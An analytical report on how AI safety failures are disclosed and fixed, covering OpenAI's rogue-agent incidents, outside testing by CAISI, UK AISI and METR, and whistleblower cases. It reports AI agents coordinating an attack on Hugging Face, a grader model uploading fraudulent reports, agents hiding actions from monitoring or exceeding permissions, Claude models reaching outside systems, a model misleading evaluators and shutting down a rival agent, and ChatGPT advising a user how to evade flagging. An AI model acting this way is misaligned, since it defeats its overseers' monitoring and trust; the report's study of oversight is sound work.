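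Mandatory reporting would not by itself solve the problem. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Commission received a report but did not tell the public until journalists asked. A law would meet Johnston's objection only if it covered misalignment that caused little immediate damage and required companies to publish what they found.

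### Did the agents' behaviour improve?

OpenAI's silence and its agents' conduct were separate failures. The acknowledgement largely fixed the silence about this incident, although it left unclear when OpenAI had found out. It had no effect on the posts, which had largely stopped by late June. OpenAI seems to have shut down the posting on its own after its employees visited the site, more than ten weeks before any publicity.

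But shutting down one group of agents did not remove the underlying problem. About two weeks later, other OpenAI models used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers believed separate groups of agents were responsible. That supports OpenAI's claim that the incidents were unrelated, but it also suggests that the behaviour is more widespread. If OpenAI had published what it knew in June, outsiders could have pressed it to tighten its controls before the breach, though they would have had only about two weeks to do so.

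By October, OpenAI reported broader changes. It said it had strengthened its security controls, stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of its evaluations and all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These changes would count as remediation if they work, but outsiders can't check that without access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI made the changes in response to several incidents, including ones it had found itself, so the wiki story was only part of the reason for them.

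OpenAI also said it had improved how it grades its models, which may matter more than the restrictions. It uses automated graders to score models' answers, and a grader that fails to detect cheating rewards the model for it. Yoshua Bengio has argued that this probably happened before the Hugging Face attack. In the hospital bed case, the grader did not consistently flag what the model had done and marked some of its answers correct.

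In the 6 October incident, three weeks after OpenAI launched its framework, a model that the company was using as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

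## What do private reports from outside testers achieve?

Private reports from external testers have led developers to fix specific technical weaknesses, in one case within a business day. The reports have done less to change a company's general argument that its models are safe. Developers let these testers examine internal safeguards, documents and sometimes unreleased products, whereas the volunteers who tracked rogue agents across the open web could see only what the agents had left in public. In exchange for this access, testers usually accept limits on what they can publish.

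### What testers can see and what they can publish

Access before a release is more useful than access afterwards, because the developer can fix a weakness before any customer uses the product. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) only after the model was public. By contrast, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its user. CAISI used the early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version.

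UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of those safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous content. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep trying. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so while the access helps testers find weaknesses sooner, some of those weaknesses would be much harder for anyone else to exploit.

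Publication is more contentious. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026. A fact about how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and important evidence about the models' risks.

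METR proposed that week that developers should allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that it was developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
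| Second | More information | Its findings, without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions and the evaluator can challenge them in public |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks.

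Redaction rules can greatly affect how readers judge a tester's evidence. Suppose a tester concludes that a company's monitoring is weak and gives five examples, and the company removes three. If the tester can't mention the removal, readers see a harsh conclusion with only two examples and may think the evidence is thin. If the tester can say that the conclusion depends on removed material, readers at least know that more evidence exists, although they still can't check it.

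Some of METR's agreements have allowed the second kind of statement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR told readers that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

### Weaknesses that developers fixed

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. It reported this to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

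UK AISI worked with OpenAI for months, and the two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain the classifiers that flag dangerous content. OpenAI does not say how many led to no change.

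The evidence that these fixes worked is better for the UK project than for the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI kept attacking the safeguards as OpenAI changed them, and by the end it could get past the whole system only with sophisticated techniques that triggered many warnings. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI does not mention any retest of the ChatGPT Agent flaws by CAISI.

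Both governments have endorsed the general account. NIST credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and UK AISI welcomed both companies' posts about the work. But the institutes helped produce these successes and had good reason to advertise them. Neither the institutes nor the companies have said what share of the reports led to a fix.

Barton-Cooper's report to xAI received only an automated reply, while OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI reported. OpenAI had been working with CAISI for more than a year and had asked it to look for problems, so CAISI's report was unlikely to go unread. A government agency is also harder to ignore than an individual researcher. The type of failure probably mattered too, since a company can often fix a specific security flaw without making the product less useful or delaying a launch. Because OpenAI described the flaws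 only after fixing them, attackers gained little from the disclosure.

Another private review at OpenAI produced fixes that are harder to check. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal system for monitoring AI agents, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. This was separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they could not take their company laptops out of the building.

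The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system, and another might have let OpenAI's coding agents exceed their permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose what it had removed.

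OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, so readers of the public summary have only the company's word that the repairs work. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system during the review and might have found some of the weaknesses itself. Still, the private report very likely helped, because it gave OpenAI's engineers specific faults to repair.

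Preparing for an outside review can also expose a failure before the reviewer has reported anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed.

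Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company notified the affected organisations and published an account of the fourth incident on 9 September. Anthropic says it found the missing transcripts through its work for METR, though it might have found them anyway. An outsider would have had little chance of finding this incident, which happened in January during a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

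### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Testers have found it harder to change a company's overall assessment of its own safety. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and gives METR extra material for reviewing them. METR first criticizes the reports privately and usually publishes a verdict later, which gives Anthropic something close to advance notice.

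In the first of these reviews, METR (2025) examined a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR and Anthropic both revised their documents during the review, and METR judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. METR (2026) then reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak.

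Revisions did not always satisfy METR. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) published a critical review in May, along with an updated version that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make in response to private criticism. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

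METR's review of 20 October 2026, which dealt with misalignment, is a good example of how much a tester with privileged access can add and how much can stay hidden. Anthropic's risk report of 14 August covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the Japanese technology site ITmedia reported. In controlled experiments, Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

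Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for the "low" rating. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It expected little harm from the misalignment it already knew about, and considered it very unlikely that it had missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere. It also thought its safeguards would probably reduce the danger if a model did try to cause a catastrophe.

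Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's risk rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

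That is much weaker support than the shared word "low" suggests. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, it becomes less safe as it improves, unless the safeguards improve too. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, and might recognise tests more often than it expected. An error about capabilities would undermine the part of the argument that METR found most convincing.

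Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the risk report. It contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not examine the examples, but they learned that the withheld evidence was less reassuring than the published evidence, which only someone with access to the internal version could have told them.

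Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and deserves credit for doing neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments, but they didn't alter its conclusions. Still, a company's power to veto makes a series of published reviews difficult to interpret, because the public never sees the reviews a company blocks. METR said it expected different terms for future work.

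The review also doesn't count as a fix. Anthropic would have to strengthen its monitoring to address the weakness the review identified, and someone with inside access would have to confirm that it had.

### How Anthropic answered METR

Anthropic responded publicly when METR released its next findings on 5 November. METR had examined about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees to find out how quickly the company's AI development was accelerating. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also said Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

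The accompanying review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed the same pattern as the October one. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. This time METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information. Anthropic's redactions still kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

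Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security.

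Anthropic's argument about helping others is reasonable, but it could justify secrecy indefinitely. OpenAI could safely describe the flaws in ChatGPT Agent once it had fixed them, whereas no fix will make it safe to publish a method for speeding up AI research, at least until competitors know it anyway. The argument also covers the information that outsiders would need to judge whether Anthropic is approaching a dangerous threshold.

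### Can testers criticise a company that controls their access?

SE Gyges, who writes the newsletter Very Sane AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for financial auditors, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose accounts they were checking.

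METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its work, but its research depends on AI companies giving it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them. A tester that publishes a harsh review therefore risks losing the access it needs to do useful reviews in the future, and the company could replace it with a more lenient tester.

METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence against the worst version of this worry. METR published a critical review in May 2026, and by October Anthropic had given it more access and better publication rights. Gyges was writing in September, before METR published its October verdict, which a captured reviewer would probably not have published. But Anthropic had reasons to be generous that autumn. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on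 the whole industry to accept embedded evaluators. A company under less scrutiny might respond to criticism differently, and Gyges is right that only Anthropic's own promise guarantees METR's access.

Public attention may also have helped METR obtain those terms. Anthropic announced them in the same week that Reuters reported on the companies' demands for control and METR published its proposals. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. But Amodei had committed the company to embedded evaluators a month earlier, so publicity probably influenced the details more than the decision to let METR in.

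Government institutes don't depend on companies for money or office space, but their access is voluntary too. In 2024, NIST announced that CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under which it planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. UK AISI says its work on developers' safeguards is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help leading developers make their systems more secure. An institute can do both by sharing its results only with governments and companies. That approach suits flaws the developer is willing to fix, but if the developer refuses to fix one, the public may never find out about it.

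UK AISI sometimes publishes its findings. In 2026 it released a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own cybersecurity tests, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's September assessment covered the four other incidents but not this one, though Anthropic said it planned to examine the transcripts from this one too.

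## What happens when employees raise concerns inside the company?

Companies often listen to employees who warn them about a safety failure but don't fix it until outsiders find out. In the three best-documented cases, all at Microsoft or OpenAI, staff knew about the failure well before the public did. The companies announced most of their changes only after journalists or officials became involved, although OpenAI said in two cases that it had already begun the work. Staff can see much more than external testers, but they depend on the company for their salary and often for valuable shares.

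### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, told the company in December 2023 that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. Jones says Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which did not reply. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3, and took it down when Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

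In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. Both companies responded that his technique did not bypass their safety systems. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. This time he focused on the images Copilot Designer produced from ordinary requests, such as sexualised women at the scene of a car accident and teenagers with assault rifles. He said he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, and that Microsoft had refused. He had also asked Microsoft to stop rating the Android app as suitable for everyone.

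CNBC recreated the images and published the story the same day. Two days later, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts from the story, including the one for armed teenagers. The prompt "car accident" still produced violent images.

Publicity almost certainly caused those changes, because the blocked prompts matched the ones in the article. It achieved much less in January, when Jones described a technique that the companies could dispute. In March, anyone with the app could see the failure. Microsoft also chose the easiest fix available. Blocking a few phrases took days and left the product on sale, although Jones had asked for it to be withdrawn.

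### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention it, so the people best placed to report a safety failure could not explain their silence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that while still at OpenAI, Kokotajlo had suggested to chief executive Sam Altman that the company "pivot to safety" and put more resources into safeguards. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but very little changed.

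Altman reacted very differently to the Vox story, saying the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. He added that staff had been correcting the paperwork for about a month. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

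This fully fixed the problem for most of the people affected, and they could confirm it by reading the letter OpenAI sent them. The fix was also easy, since OpenAI only had to give up a threat it said it had never used. Even if Altman was right that the correction was under way, nobody had told the former employees, who were still keeping quiet.

On 4 June a group of current and former staff published an open letter, often called the "right to warn" letter. Sherry counts 13 signers, of whom 11 had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to:

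- stop banning criticism by former employees
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators
- support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not retaliate against staff who go public after official channels have failed.

The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024), Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial".

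Later that year OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns, which tells staff how to report a problem and confirms that they may go to regulators. The open letter probably contributed, as did a complaint that whistleblowers made that summer to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements. OpenAI did not adopt the letter's last request, which was to protect employees who go public.

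### Tumbler Ridge

The most serious case began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. Over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself.

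The *Journal* revealed the internal debate ten days later. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI confirmed that it had considered telling the police but said the case had not met its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company had contacted the police after the attack.

Accounts differ on who decided not to report the user to the police. According to Fortune (2026), the group of staff made that decision themselves. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a later *Journal* story, reports that employees argued for telling the police and OpenAI's leaders decided not to. Lawsuits filed in September allege that the investigations team judged the chats a credible threat and recommended a referral, and that the department responsible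 for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the team (WYSO, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that political or public relations concerns played any part. The statement WYSO quotes contains no denial that investigators recommended a referral. It is therefore reasonably well established that some staff wanted to call the police, but not who turned them down or why.

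Their warning was also part of a wider dispute over when OpenAI should contact the police. Mint describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which staff from several departments reviewed about ten cases to settle the question. The investigators wanted many more referrals than the usual 15 to 30 a year. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company thought an unannounced police visit could itself distress a young person and their family.

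That concern was serious because staff who read chats about violence cannot know which users will act. In one case that OpenAI did not report, a Texas teenager role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT for hours and uploaded a map of the school, but employees knew of no later violence by the teenager. OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police missed at least one killer, in Tumbler Ridge, but that case does not show how many harmless people the police would have visited under a lower threshold.

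### Did publicity change OpenAI's rules?

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* reported that they demanded changes and suggested that the government might impose its own. Two days later Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, replied with a list of commitments. O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under its current rules.

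The letter is unusually helpful about causes, because OpenAI explained where some of the changes came from:

| Change | What prompted it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for telling the police, with advice from mental health experts | OpenAI does not say | Some of the work began "several months" before the letter |
| A direct contact for Canadian police | A request from the ministers | Promised on 26 February |
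| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI announced it after finding that the attacker had opened a second account | Promised on 26 February |

Government pressure clearly produced the police contact. The referral criteria matter most, and the evidence on them is mixed. Under the old rule, OpenAI looked for a target, a means and a time, which a user may never mention to a chatbot. If OpenAI relaxed that rule before the attack, as the letter suggests, the staff who had argued for more referrals may have partly persuaded the company in private.

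OpenAI also needed to apply the relaxed rule to old cases. It had banned Van Rootselaar under the old criteria, and reviewing old bans under the new ones might have led it to call the police before February. After the attack, the Canadian government asked for that review. The Logic reports that Altman told the minister reassessments were already under way, and that the minister asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new rules.

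In April Altman apologised to the town, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out the revised procedure. Trained reviewers assess flagged chats, and a smaller number of cases are investigated further. OpenAI says it notifies the police when there is an imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not spelled out a plan.

A simple test of whether OpenAI follows the new procedure would be to compare the number of referrals each year with the earlier figure of 15 to 30. British Columbia's government was not satisfied and sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had taken no meaningful steps to address the community's concerns, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler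 Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province has since elected a new government. In November Sharma, who was leaving office, asked the incoming premier to confirm that the case would continue.

ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid being flagged, according to Mother Jones reporting summarised in CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). A better referral rule would not fix this failure, because reviewers can only refer the chats they see.

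### Were the warnings ignored because they were private?

In all three cases, somebody at the company who could have acted already knew about the failure.

| Case | What insiders knew or said | First response | What outsiders added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Designer | Jones reported weak safeguards and harmful images | Microsoft kept the product on sale | Journalists recreated the images | Microsoft blocked some prompts within two days |
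| Exit agreements | Departing staff knew the terms, and Kokotajlo refused them | OpenAI kept the terms in force | Vox published the terms and the signed documents | OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week |
| Tumbler Ridge | Some staff wanted to call the police | OpenAI banned the account only | The *Journal* revealed the debate, and ministers demanded changes | OpenAI announced new rules within a week, some of them begun earlier |

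Private reporting alone does not explain the delays well. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's private report, but the fix did not require it to give up anything it wanted. By contrast, Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw a product, and OpenAI's investigators asked the company to accept less privacy for users. Managers could refuse both requests without explaining themselves to anyone outside their companies.

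Privacy still matters because a manager who rejects a private warning faces no consequences unless the harm occurs and somebody later finds the email. When a warning is public, the company has to give customers, courts and ministers a reason for rejecting it. An internal rule could have some of the same effect if it required a named person to answer each warning in writing and let the employee appeal to someone who does not run the product.

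Access to senior people was not enough at OpenAI. Five people told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns, including with the board, since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. One worry was that anyone with access to the company's code could read the technical details of many unrelated projects. In 2023, after a hacker had stolen details about GPT-4, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave board members a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company.

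Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two other employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. This was close to what later went wrong. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI about the breach, its reply of 31 August did not mention these warnings.

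In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of NDTV's sources. Outside researchers had also broken into employees' ChatGPT accounts in July, reached some internal systems and told the company. Because these events overlapped, the breach, the publicity and the researchers' report may each have contributed to the decision. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. After Reuters asked for comment, it announced that it was planning another "internal security sprint".

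Internal warnings that succeed, like other private criticism, rarely become public. The meeting that Mint describes also covered a Tennessee student who appeared to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. OpenAI had reported the student to the police, which may have prevented an attack, but the report became public only because people leaked an argument about other cases. If OpenAI made 15 to 30 such referrals a year, its internal system led to action every few weeks without the public knowing.

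### The firing of three OpenAI researchers

Employees can lose their jobs over contact with outsiders, even when that contact is part of their work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

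OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns. It suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff examined the researchers' personal phones and found that some had set their chats with that person to delete automatically. The three deny sharing confidential information.

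Deleted messages cannot settle the dispute, because people delete messages to hide leaks and also to keep conversations private from their employer. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, but it could show the evidence to an independent reviewer without publishing it.

Whoever is right, the firings may discourage other staff from raising concerns, as the three warn in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. Constantin reports that they wanted answers by 13 November.

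### What protects employees now?

Few developers have published their rules on whistleblowing, which is an insider's report of wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it graded to have published its full policy, and noted that it had done so after the exit agreements came to light. A published policy lets staff compare the rules before they join and lets outsiders point out when a company breaks them, but the company can still decide for itself whether it has complied. Karl Koch, who has a stake in the question because his organisation helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the October firings show the danger of leaving that judgment to the companies.

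California's SB 53 gives some employees legal protection. A developer of frontier models may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk
- a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk.

Employees can report concerns to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, or to a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them even without the report.

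SB 53 also requires large developers to respond to internal warnings. They must provide an anonymous channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the warnings and the company's responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Under these rules, managers can still reject a warning, but they can't ignore it or keep it from the board.

However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A "catastrophic" risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people and injured about two dozen, so an investigator who wanted to warn the authorities about a similar user would probably not qualify. An engineer in Jones's position probably wouldn't either, though other laws protect employees who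 report illegal conduct.

The employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach would have a better claim, because SB 53 covers certain cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. They would still have to show reasonable grounds to believe the danger was large enough to qualify. The law does not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. It does not protect disclosures to journalists either.

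The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it might cover a case like Tumbler Ridge. Workers could report to regulators, to Congress or inside the company, and could not sign these rights away in an exit agreement.

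The Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then.

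## How do the rules for reporting AI vulnerabilities handle the same choice?

Software security researchers' standard practice is to report a fault privately, give the vendor a deadline, and then publish. This suits faults that attackers could exploit and that the vendor can repair. Many AI safety failures don't fit that description, and most AI companies' reporting policies don't mention them.

### How coordinated disclosure works

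A report usually goes through six steps:

1. The finder privately sends the vendor a technical description, with enough detail to reproduce the fault.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, ideally within a promised number of days.
3. The vendor's security staff "triage" it. They reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is and decide whether it is a vulnerability at all.
4. The vendor writes, tests and releases a fix, sometimes with the finder's help.
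5. If the vendor has not released a fix by a date announced at the start, the deadline expires.
6. The finder publishes the details, either after the fix or at the deadline.

Some researchers prefer immediate full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything on the first day. Users learn of the danger at once and the vendor is under pressure to fix the fault quickly, but attackers may exploit it before the fix is ready. Under the opposite policy, the finder tells only the vendor and never publishes. Attackers learn nothing from the finder, but the vendor can take as long as it likes, and anyone else who discovers the fault can use it in the meantime.

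For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to fix the vulnerabilities they reported. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding vulnerabilities in widely used software. Project Zero therefore gave vendors 90 days to fix each vulnerability before it published the details. By July 2025, it had set that deadline for 2,131 vulnerabilities, and vendors had fixed 2,036 of them (95.5%) before publication.

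That rate doesn't show how much the deadline contributed, because vendors may have been improving anyway and a report from Google is hard to ignore. The timing of the fixes does suggest that vendors were working towards the deadline. Of 1,927 vulnerabilities reported since February 2015, vendors fixed 238 in the two weeks after the 90-day deadline, and Project Zero allowed this extra time only to vendors that had committed to finishing within it.

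In July 2025 Project Zero added a public notice to its process. Within about a week of each report, the team would name the vendor and product and give the report date and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The main aim was to help companies that build on other companies' products. A phone maker, for example, may not know that its chip supplier has a fix to pass on. The notices were still appearing in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed several faults reported to Apple on 30 October.

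An early notice makes it public that a vulnerability has been reported but keeps the details secret, so outsiders can see how long the vendor takes to respond. There was no public record of Barton-Cooper's report to xAI until Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote about it ten months later.

### Why a deadline speeds up a fix

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) sets out the reasoning in an economic model. A vendor decides when to release a patch, and a "social planner", representing a body such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep the vulnerability secret. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports.

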